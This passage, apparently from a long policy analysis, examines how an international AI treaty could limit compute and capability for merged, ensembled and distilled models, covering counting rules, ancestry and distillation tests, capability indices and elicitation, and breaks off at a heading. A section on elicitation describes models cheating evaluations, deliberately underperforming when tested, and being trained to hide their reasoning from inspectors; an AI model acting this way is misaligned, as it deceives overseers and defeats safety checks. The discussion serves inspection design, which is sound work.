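total = Σ C(r) + Σ 2·N(t)·W(t)

C(r) is the compute of training run r, and the first sum includes each run in the family tree once. N(t) is the number of parameters in teacher t, and W(t) is the number of tokens the teacher wrote or scored for the student.

In case A, counting each training run once gives 8.4 × 10^23 + 10 × 10^23, or 1.84 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the ten copies' totals instead gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times the cap, because that sum includes the base run ten times. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend counting each run once for merged models.

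The largest-contributor rule assigns a combined model the compute total of the contributor that used the most. Erben and colleagues suggest it for models that start from the weights of several others, such as a mixture-of-experts model. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP are joined in this way, they think the result should by default count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, because joining models mostly reuses abilities they already have.

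The lower-cap rule reduces the limit for any model that learned from another, without changing how compute is counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes dividing the limit by ten, which would lower it to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. A treaty cap of 10^24 would fall to 10^23. Pistillo and Villalobos don't include merging among the kinds of reuse they discuss, but the table assumes that a treaty would cover it.

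| Case | Final run only | Family tree | Largest contributor | Final run against the lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the merge | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| B, the ensemble | 0.84 | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 (ordinary cap, since no model learned from another) |
| C, the old teacher | 0.08 | 10.7 | 10 | 0.84 |
| D, the taught student | 0.84 | 12.0 | 0.84 | 8.4 |

Each figure is a multiple of the applicable cap, so anything above 1 is illegal. In case D, training the ten teachers takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, their lessons take 2.8 × 10^24 and the student takes 8.4 × 10^23, for a family-tree total of 1.2 × 10^25. In case C, the lessons add 6 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.07 × 10^25.

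Only the family-tree rule catches all four cases, and applying it to the ensemble still requires a legal definition of when several models form one system. Erben and colleagues would not add up the training compute of an ensemble's members, because they argue that a group seldom has abilities that none of its members has.

In case C, the student falls below the lower cap because its own training run is so small, even though this is the only case with a teacher above the cap. Adding the compute for the lessons would bring the student's count to about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly seven times the lower cap. Pistillo and Villalobos also propose covering every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, which would cover this one without the addition.

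### Do the totals track capability?

The family-tree total is about right for the merge. The experiments on merging suggested that the model in case A is equivalent to a single training run of between 1 and 2 times the cap, and the rule counts it as 1.84 times the cap.

The total greatly overstates the capability of students. The student in case D probably performs like a model trained near the cap, but the rule counts it as twelve times the cap. In case C, the student predicts general text about as well as a model trained with 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but the rule counts more than 60 times that much compute. The gap would be smaller on reasoning tasks, where a student can come close to its teacher's performance.

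An overcount is less dangerous under a cap than an undercount, since it forbids harmless models but lets no dangerous ones through. The family-tree rule also prevents developers from accumulating capability over many legal runs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, then trains a second model with the same amount, using the first as its teacher. The second model counts for 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP even without the compute used for the teaching itself, so it is illegal. The developer must either start from scratch each time or keep the total compute of all generations within the cap. Training in many short rounds and merging after each one doesn't evade the cap either, because the compute from every round still counts.

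The largest-contributor rule has no such effect, because a hundredth generation counts the same as the first if all the runs are equally large. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of this and would change the rule if it happened. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for a regulator choosing which models to examine, but under a cap, the first model built this way might be the one the treaty was meant to prevent.

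The two recommendations would also make the same training legal or illegal depending on how the developer combined the models. The ten copies in case A would count for 1.84 × 10^24 FLOP, over the limit, if the developer averaged them. They would count for only 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, under the limit, if it used them to start a mixture-of-experts model, not counting any joint training.

The evidence for the factor of ten depends on whether a developer wants to match an earlier model or surpass it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which programs that learn by trial and error reused earlier programs' training. Matching the earlier program took 10 to 15 times less compute than starting from scratch, but surpassing it took only 2 to 5 times less. Somebody evading a cap usually wants to surpass existing legal models, so a factor of ten may be too strict. Its practical advantage is that inspectors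 only need to know whether a model had a teacher, not how much compute the teacher took.

### What counts as part of the project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for a broader count than any of these rules. It would include everything a developer spends on a project, such as training the teacher, preparing the data and testing versions it later abandons. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. V3 learned partly from R1, but the figure left out R1's training. The published R1 was built on V3's base model, so an inspector who added the two models' totals would count that base twice.

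Counting abandoned runs can change the total considerably. If the developer in case A trained thirty copies and merged the best ten, Casper and colleagues would count all thirty and arrive at 3.84 × 10^24 FLOP, while the family-tree total would stay at 1.84 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would leave out the other twenty because they think discarded experiments add to general knowledge rather than to one model's abilities. Choosing the best ten of thirty improves the merge, but probably by much less than one would expect from the extra compute. The broad count makes more sense as a limit on how much compute a developer may use than as a measure of what a model can do.

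Casper and colleagues would exempt models and data that anyone can download for free, because records of how other people made them are often poor and everyone already has access to their capabilities. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months, so that a developer can't remove a half-finished model's compute from the count by publishing it.

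This exemption would be much more harmful in a treaty. If the old teacher in case C is a published model, its 10^25 FLOP isn't counted, and the student's total is 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP (its own training plus the lessons), which is under the cap. The six-month exception doesn't help when another organisation published the teacher. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as one developer, but two laboratories that cooperate without a contract would count separately, and governments could easily encourage such cooperation.

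They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer can justify this to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it can also raise capability. They would instead exempt minor operations that together use less than 20 per cent of the total. A model declared at 10^24 FLOP could then have used 1.25 × 10^24. They consider that acceptable because legal thresholds are ten times apart, but a state under a cap would have a strong incentive to use the full allowance.

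The reporting rules that Casper and colleagues propose would transfer to a treaty more easily. Developers would file an itemised account that lists and justifies each estimate and exemption. A separate limit on spending would cover outside teacher models, because a developer that buys answers from a commercial service may not know how much compute they took but does know how much it paid.

### Objections to inherited compute

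The most serious difficulty is that AI models now write much of the text available to the public. As Erben and colleagues point out, an auditor can hardly tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic, let alone which model wrote them. Even well-documented datasets are hard to trace. UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers with ratings, draws on 17 models, many of them from companies that have never disclosed their training compute.

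If a model inherited compute from every model that wrote some of its training text, almost any model trained on recent web pages would inherit far more than 10^24 FLOP and exceed the cap before its training began. The lower-cap rule has a similar problem, because nearly every new model would count as reused and the usual limit would become 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators who wanted that limit could adopt it directly, without debating how to treat teacher models.

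A narrower rule would count a teacher model's compute only if the developer generated, commissioned or bought that model's outputs. This resembles the European exemption for public synthetic data and has the same weakness, because private outputs become public once somebody posts them. The six-month exception would address developers who publish their own outputs, but not those who use outputs published by somebody else.

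Industry has focused on generated data that developers discard. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) included questions on how to estimate training compute. One response, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the EU to drop compute tracking for synthetic data altogether. It argued that developers seldom train the final model on a whole generated dataset, and that nobody can isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep.

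If the developer in case C kept only one in ten of the teacher's answers, producing 1 trillion usable tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^23. The compute for training the student and generating its training data would rise from 0.68 to 6.1 times the cap, although the student trained on the same number of tokens. Erben and colleagues conclude that no standard figure for compute per sample is possible because developers discard such different shares of the samples they generate.

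However, a developer needs to isolate the useful part only if the rule counts nothing else. The European Commission included discarded samples in the count, so a developer can use its records of chip use to add up the compute for everything the teacher model produced. Leaving generation out would also exempt some of the most compute-intensive training methods. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so more than 99 per cent of this compute went into generating the training data.

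Erben and colleagues would count that work because the moves were useful mainly to the program at that moment. They would exclude data that other models could use equally well, which they compare to an ordinary dataset. Their test would count a teacher's probabilities for a student's text but not a collection of the teacher's written answers. That distinction seems wrong for a treaty, since DeepSeek's R1 passed on its reasoning to other models through written answers.

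A third complaint is that the family-tree rule groups small students of very large teachers with far more capable systems. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP. If the tokens come from a teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP, the rule puts the student above ten times the cap. Drafters could instead count only a share of the teacher's compute, but Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate that share. Even if researchers showed that a particular teacher had improved a student's scores, they would have no reliable way to convert the improvement into FLOP.

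A minimum size would exempt small students, including some important ones. A natural choice would be 10^22 FLOP, below which the draft treaty requires no permission. Training a student on R1's 800,000 samples takes less compute than that, so the rule would not cover the clearest known transfer of reasoning skill.

Inheritance can also penalise trivial changes. The industry response gives the example of a company that slightly modifies a model just below the threshold and so becomes responsible for one above it, which might discourage minor safety fixes. The company may not know how much compute the original model used, since developers were expected to disclose that figure to regulators but not to customers. BSA, a software trade association responding to the same consultation, warned that a rigid threshold could misidentify which companies the law covers (BSA, 2025). A treaty could reduce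 the problem by having inspectors hold the figures and tell a developer how much compute a given model would add.

Old models often lack complete records. The European Commission accepts that developers of models released before August 2025 may be missing some information about their training data, and asks them to disclose and justify the gaps. Missing compute records are probably a smaller obstacle, because so few existing models exceed the cap that a treaty body could publish one agreed figure for each and assign a high default to any it couldn't estimate. The figures needn't be precise. Even if training the teacher in case C took only half as much compute as believed, the family-tree total would still be more than five times the cap.

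### Testing weights for common descent

A developer could leave an ancestor model out of its declaration. If that model contributed weights, inspectors have a good chance of finding it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the order of a model's internal units. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 500 in one model has no particular connection with unit 500 in a model trained separately. Further training changes the units but normally leaves them in the same positions. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches fall in the same positions. If they do far more often than expected by chance, the models share an ancestor.

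Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2 and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test still worked on a model trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2. If the test's assumptions hold, inspectors can set the rate of false alarms in advance, which would help them defend an accusation.

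Those assumptions fail if a developer disguises the weights, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that matches corresponding units before comparing them. It can handle disguised weights and models of different designs, and it traced individual layers of a small Llama model to the larger model they came from. Its results on 141 unrelated pairs were what a fair test should give, and its values were close to zero for every related pair they tried. But it has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

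In case A, these tests would show that all ten copies came from one base. That would support counting the base once, and it would expose a developer who denied using it. The tests would reveal nothing about cases C and D. Zhu and colleagues class a student model as independent even if it learned everything from a teacher, because it starts from its own random weights.

### Looking for a teacher's traces

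Distillation can leave marks in what a student writes and in the probabilities it gives to text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with a reference model, usually an earlier version of the student. For each candidate teacher they calculate:

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

Here ℓ_R is the reference model's average loss on text by that teacher, and ℓ_S is the student's. A high score means that training made the teacher's text much more predictable to the student. Suppose the reference model's loss is 0.90 on teacher X's text and 0.70 on teacher Y's, and the student's losses are 0.60 and 0.55. The student has a lower loss on Y's text, but so does the reference model. X is the more likely teacher because its score is higher, 0.30 against 0.15.

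This test picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven published students they tested. These tasks were easier, though, because they assumed that the true teacher was on the list. When the test also had to establish whether it was, accuracy was 82.9 per cent for new students of teachers the test had been calibrated on. For other teachers, accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In 5 of 19 trials with the true teacher missing from the list, the test identified a wrong one with high confidence. An inspector relying on such a result would add the wrong model's compute to the total.

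The method also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they identified none of the published students correctly. Companies that hide their models' reasoning from customers also hide it from outside investigators, but a treaty could require them to show it to inspectors.

An earlier version of the student that has not yet learned from the teacher may be equally hard to get. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that various groups had trained further from students of R1. With the right earlier version and mathematical questions, the method of Rawat and colleagues traced all twelve to R1. With a version that had already learned from R1, it traced only three. On everyday conversation, even with the right version, it traced none of the twelve on one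 set of prompts and four on another.

Jang and colleagues propose a test that needs only text. It replaces each word with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five categories to build a grammatical profile of each candidate teacher. The test then checks whether the student's profile is closer to one candidate's than the candidates' profiles usually are to each other. It traced all twelve models to R1 on four sets of prompts and correctly found no link to R1 for the two base models that had never learned from it. Most of the twelve had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training with no new material from R1, so the traces can survive considerable further training.

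All twelve had the same well-known teacher, and telling similar teachers apart is harder. Jang and colleagues add that finding no match means only that the present evidence supports no candidate, not that the model had no teacher. Identifying the ten teachers in case D is harder still. Rawat and colleagues assume a single teacher, and *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), which traces individual sentences of a student's reasoning, leaves separating several teachers' contributions to future work. Many possible teachers have also learned from one another. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model both ranked near the top, a result they treat as preliminary and not as proof.

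Even if inspectors matched a student to the correct teacher, they would not know how much the student had learned from it. In one experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the true teacher was already identifiable after 32 training examples. The family-tree rule would add the teacher's full 10^25 FLOP for those 32 examples, just as it would for R1's 800,000.

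## Measurement studies: scoring what the combined model can do

A capability threshold limits what a system can do, however the developer built it. Inspectors would not have to find the teacher models that a student model learned from, or decide how much of the teachers' training compute to count. They would need a measure that works for systems with very uneven skills and produces scores that a developer can't easily lower before an inspection.

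### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark separates models only over a narrow range of ability, because weak models fail almost every question and strong ones answer almost all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the regularly updated form of Ho and colleagues' scale, avoids this by combining many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a logistic curve links them:

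expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
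|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. A benchmark on which strong models do badly gets a high difficulty, and a model that does well on difficult benchmarks gets a high ability. Evaluators can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets an average estimate and a 90 per cent range. The calculation uses no information about compute or training history.

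Suppose a merged model is good at machine learning and poor at abstract puzzles, scoring 59 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML result fits an ability of 150, and the ARC-AGI result fits 140. In the original version of the method, Ho and colleagues chose the ability that minimised the squared differences between expected and actual scores, which for these two results alone is about 142. This estimate is closer to 140 because ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so the same error in ability causes a larger error in the expected score. The real index requires at least four usable results per model, but more results don't help if most come from outside the merged model's strong field.

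Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scores 95.6 in Epoch AI's table, while the general-purpose LLaMA-33B, released nine months earlier, scores 106.9. Merges can be similarly uneven. FlexOlmo, for example, improved greatly in mathematics but very little in general knowledge. A treaty with only a general limit could therefore allow a merge with one dangerous speciality. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a treaty could set a limit for each field of concern. Fields without suitable benchmarks would need new ones.

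Student models have the opposite problem, because their scores may be too high. Meta's Llama 2-70B has the same size and amount of training data as the base model in case A, so training it took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Its ECI is 113.6. Microsoft's Phi-4 came out seventeen months later, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens of training text, much of it written by other models. By the 6ND formula, that is also 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, yet Phi-4 scores 131.0, and the two models' 90 per cent ranges don't overlap. Both would be legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Better methods account for some of the 17-point difference, and teacher models probably account for some more. Phi-4 may also have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, and the ECI can't show how much of the difference that explains.

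Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. In 2026 these models have trailed the best closed models by four months on the ECI, but by about seven months on a furniture assembly test reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Havard Tveit Ihle found a larger gap for Chinese models on private tests, which fits this pattern. However, *How far behind are open models?* cautions that the companies hosting open models for such tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. The AI research newsletter Interconnects notes that open models do especially badly on unusual tests such as WeirdML, though they are unexpectedly strong on many others. This is indirect evidence about distillation, because not all open models are distilled, but it is a good reason to keep a treaty's tests secret.

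The choice of benchmarks matters even when every score is correct. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3's developer. In Epoch AI's table, the two models are almost level, with K3 at 157.3 and Opus 4.8 at 157.7.

An ensemble can take the same tests as a single model, but its score depends on how much inference compute it may use. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that use more compute on each answer. The Pro version scored higher than the ordinary one by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The best models have recently improved by about 14 points a year, so 3 points equals two to three months of progress. Each of these differences is smaller than the uncertainty in the individual scores, but all four favor the Pro version.

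### The length of task a model can finish

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, developed a measure that relates capability directly to work, which an ECI score does not. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

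Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, ranging from one-second multiple-choice questions to programming projects of about 30 hours. They recorded more than 800 attempts by skilled people, which took 2,529 hours in total, to find out how long most of the tasks take. They then ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. With the logarithm of task length as the input, the curve can be written as:

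chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about one-fifth as long as their horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. By the formula with this β, a model would still complete 12 per cent of tasks ten times as long as its horizon. This matters for a treaty because a weapons laboratory might need only one success.

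The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Merging in a model specialised in biology could therefore make the combined model much more dangerous without changing its measured horizon. For this reason, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of work. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A merged model would need a separate horizon for each important field, just as it would need separate ECI scores.

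Ensembles fit this method well because METR already tests each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. A scaffold could run ten models as easily as one. METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest how much repeated attempts would add. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With many attempts and a perfect checker, it would complete about two-thirds of these tasks instead of half. If β is 0.86, that is equivalent to a horizon about 2.2 times longer, or roughly five hours. Other models might add more by solving some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

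Training on tasks similar to METR's could inflate a student's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fall in the range of lengths that matters most for recent models, so one or two extra successes raise the result considerably. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still buy or generate large numbers of cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises. The student would then be better at such exercises, but its longer horizon would suggest a broader improvement.

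### Tests of specific dangerous abilities

Treaty negotiators care more about particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or AI that can improve itself without people, than about general ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which people without specialist training simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Only some have access to a model, and the difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

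A small trial of this kind may not show whether the model helps. Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. The estimated benefit is 20 percentage points, but by the usual approximation the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −4 to 44, so the model may give no help or a great deal. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 12 and 28.

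These tests are the best suited to a merged model with one dangerous speciality, because strength or weakness in other fields can't hide the result. They also work for ensembles. Participants ask relatively few questions, so inspectors could give them the complete system with plenty of inference compute. A student model would gain little from memorised benchmark answers, since the participants have to carry out the steps. But the tests cover only dangers that somebody listed beforehand, and the combined skills of several specialist models may create one that nobody expected.

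The most important thresholds are often the hardest to turn into a test. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines how Anthropic judged, in February 2026, whether its models could automate AI research. The models had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic had not yet published its own assessment. Rival governments are unlikely to agree on what such a phrase means if a company and a friendly reviewer can't immediately settle it.

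### Tests that run out and scores that move

Benchmarks stop being useful when models score near the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. The best model scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Since about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results where scores rose from about 20 per cent to saturation in fifteen months.

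METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long. Adding harder tasks takes time, because people have to be timed completing them first. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, since METR pays at least $50 an hour. Timing fifty such tasks twice would cost at least $800,000, which a treaty organisation could easily afford, but finding hundreds of experts who can leave their jobs for a month would be harder.

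A low limit would make a shortage of hard tasks less of a problem. Llama 2-70B, trained just under the proposed cap, scores about the same on the ECI as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Lee reports that GPT-3.5 could complete only tasks about 30 seconds long. Existing tests can measure capabilities well above that level. Inspectors would run short of hard tasks only if negotiators set the limit near the compute used to train today's best models, or if better methods made legal models about as capable as those models.

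The uncertainty is a problem at every level. GPT-5.5's 90 per cent range on the ECI runs from 156.4 to 161.5, about 5 points. Epoch AI's scores for Meta's models allow a rough conversion to compute. Llama 2-70B used ten times as much training compute as Llama 2-7B and scored 15 points higher, while in the Llama 3.1 family, a fiftyfold increase raised the score by less than 14 points. At those rates, a 5-point difference corresponds to between 2 and 4 times as much training compute. The merge in case A probably performs like a single run of 1 to 2 times the cap, so inspectors often couldn't distinguish it from a legal model. Llama 2-70B's range is wider still, at more than 11 points, though inspectors could narrow it by running many more tests.

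Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. With intervals this wide, the burden of proof matters more than the exact limit. Under a treaty that banned systems with horizons above 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would be legal if inspectors had to prove a violation, but illegal if its developer had to prove compliance.

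A model's score can also change even if the model stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ECI of 140.5 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 143.0 in the September 2026 data, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so each new result can shift other scores. A treaty limit of 142 would have allowed the model under the first table and banned it under the second. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also changed the estimates for 14 models when it introduced new tasks, although most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. A treaty could avoid such changes by fixing the difficulties and slopes of its benchmarks when it is signed, and by using several models from that time to calibrate any replacement benchmarks.

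### Bringing out a model's full ability

All these results depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to get a model's best performance. Before its main tests, METR tries scaffolds on a separate set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs each test task six times and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

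Further training can bring out more capability than any scaffold. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and released less than a month later, scores 139.7. This 6.6-point gain is larger than any between an ordinary OpenAI model and its Pro version. Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly meant that the time horizon doubled. An inspector who had tested only V3 would have badly underestimated what its owner could soon do with it. The same applies to a student model approved before its developer adds reinforcement learning.

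Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, for example by passing the automatic check without doing the task. METR uses other models, keywords and manual checks to search for suspicious runs, and people decide which ones to re-score.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. A model might recognise that it is being tested and hold back, or a developer might train it to fail on tasks that look like an inspection. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but also exposed many cases of cheating. METR's confidence rose further after OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Both methods would be less reliable against a state that wanted to deceive inspectors, because the state could lie on the checklist and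 train the model to hide its reasoning.

Inspectors with access to the weights could use a stronger method. They could fine-tune a copy of the model on a small number of correct solutions and test it again on different tasks. If a little training produced a large improvement, the model probably had the ability already. They could also investigate any scores that were surprisingly low for the model's training compute or pretraining loss. An ensemble would be harder to check this way, because an operator could leave out its best model.

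### Finding out before the model exists

Inspectors can know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but they can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. This is why MIRI settled for a compute cap. By the time tests show that a model exceeds a capability threshold, its developer already has the weights and may have copied them.

Testing during training would reduce this problem. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, and inspectors could test these and stop the run before it reached the limit. The tests would have to become much more frequent in the later stages, because a short period of training can have large effects, as it did for the models trained on R1's outputs. Merging existing copies takes almost no time, so inspectors would have to test the merged model before anyone else could use it. Combining models in an ensemble involves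 no training that inspectors could interrupt.

A safety margin would allow for improvements after the test. Suppose negotiators consider an ECI of 150 dangerous. They could subtract 2.5 points for measurement error, 3 for a larger inference budget and 6.5 for further training, and prohibit anything above 138. These allowances come from GPT-5.5 and R1, so another system could gain more. METR's review of Anthropic's report mentions a similar allowance for better scaffolds developed within three months. At the rates seen in Meta's models, 12 points correspond to 6 to 30 times the training compute. Legal developers would have to give up that much to protect against improvements that might never happen.

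Inspectors could also forecast a large model's score from smaller ones trained in the same way, by extending the straight line that Ho and colleagues found between score and the logarithm of compute. When tested on the scores in Epoch AI's table, this method gives forecasts that are too high for both Llama 3.1 and Llama 2. For Llama 3.1, a line through the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters predicts a score of about 134 for the 405-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 129. For Llama 2, a line through the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters predicts 125 for the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 points above its actual score. A forecast that is too high is safer for a treaty than one that is too low, but it would also lead the treaty to prohibit many harmless runs.

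Two points are too few for a good forecast, so a treaty could require a developer to train a longer series of small models first. The series would have to use everything planned for the large run, including the teacher models and the later reinforcement learning. If the developer changed any of these afterwards, the forecast would no longer apply. The forecast would also not cover how the finished model might perform in an ensemble with others.

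### What a usable definition must fix

A clause that merely prohibited "systems with an ECI above 138" could not be enforced fairly, because the same weights can produce many different scores. The treaty would have to settle at least the points in the table.

| What to fix | Why the result depends on it | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | A model may do much better in an ensemble or with a checker | Test the whole system as its operator runs it, and each model in it separately |
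| Tools | A scaffold can give a model abilities it lacks alone | Provide an agreed set, including code execution, search and the best available checkers |
| Inference budget | OpenAI's Pro versions scored up to 3 ECI points higher | Set a maximum FLOP per task, high enough that more would add little |
| Elicitation effort | R1 scored 6.6 points above V3 | Require a stated amount of expert work and fine-tuning, using separate practice tasks |
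| Tasks | A general score can hide a dangerous speciality | Use secret tasks in each listed field, with difficulties fixed in advance |
| Error margin | GPT-5.5's range is 5 points wide | Require the upper end of the range to be below the limit |
| Who tests | Developers can choose which results to report | Use a joint inspection team with access to the weights and all results |

If the treaty used time horizons, it would also have to specify whose working time counts. In one experiment by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the people who maintained the software. A ten-hour limit based on contractors' working time could therefore equal less than one hour of a maintainer's.

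Outside testers are getting better access, but developers set the terms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff for its report on the pace of research at Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted much of the published version, partly to avoid showing others how to speed up their own work. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

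Governments would have the same concern about each other's inspectors. Inspectors would also need to keep the test tasks secret, because a developer who saw them could train its model on them. A possible compromise is to run the tests in the developer's country, on a sealed computer that both sides have examined. The developer would load the weights, the inspectors would load the tasks, and only the scores would leave the machine. But inspectors would also need to fine-tune the model and read its reasoning to check whether it was underperforming, so the developer would have to reveal more than the scores.

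## Measurement studies: pretraining loss as a shared limit

Inspectors can measure a model's pretraining loss at any point in the run, without choosing tasks, building scaffolds or timing human experts. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December with data on how much the measure leaves out.

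### Calculating log-perplexity

Suppose a text continues with the three tokens "The", " cat" and " sat", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 as it reaches each one. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

log-perplexity = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223)/3 = 0.768

The perplexity is e^0.768, or about 2.15, the same score as a model guessing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

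A real test averages over far more tokens, so chance has little effect on the result. If the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and were independent, a million tokens would give a standard error of 0.0015. Losses on neighbouring tokens are correlated, which makes the true error larger, but a big test set still gives a much more precise figure than a capability index.

### Pachocki's proposal

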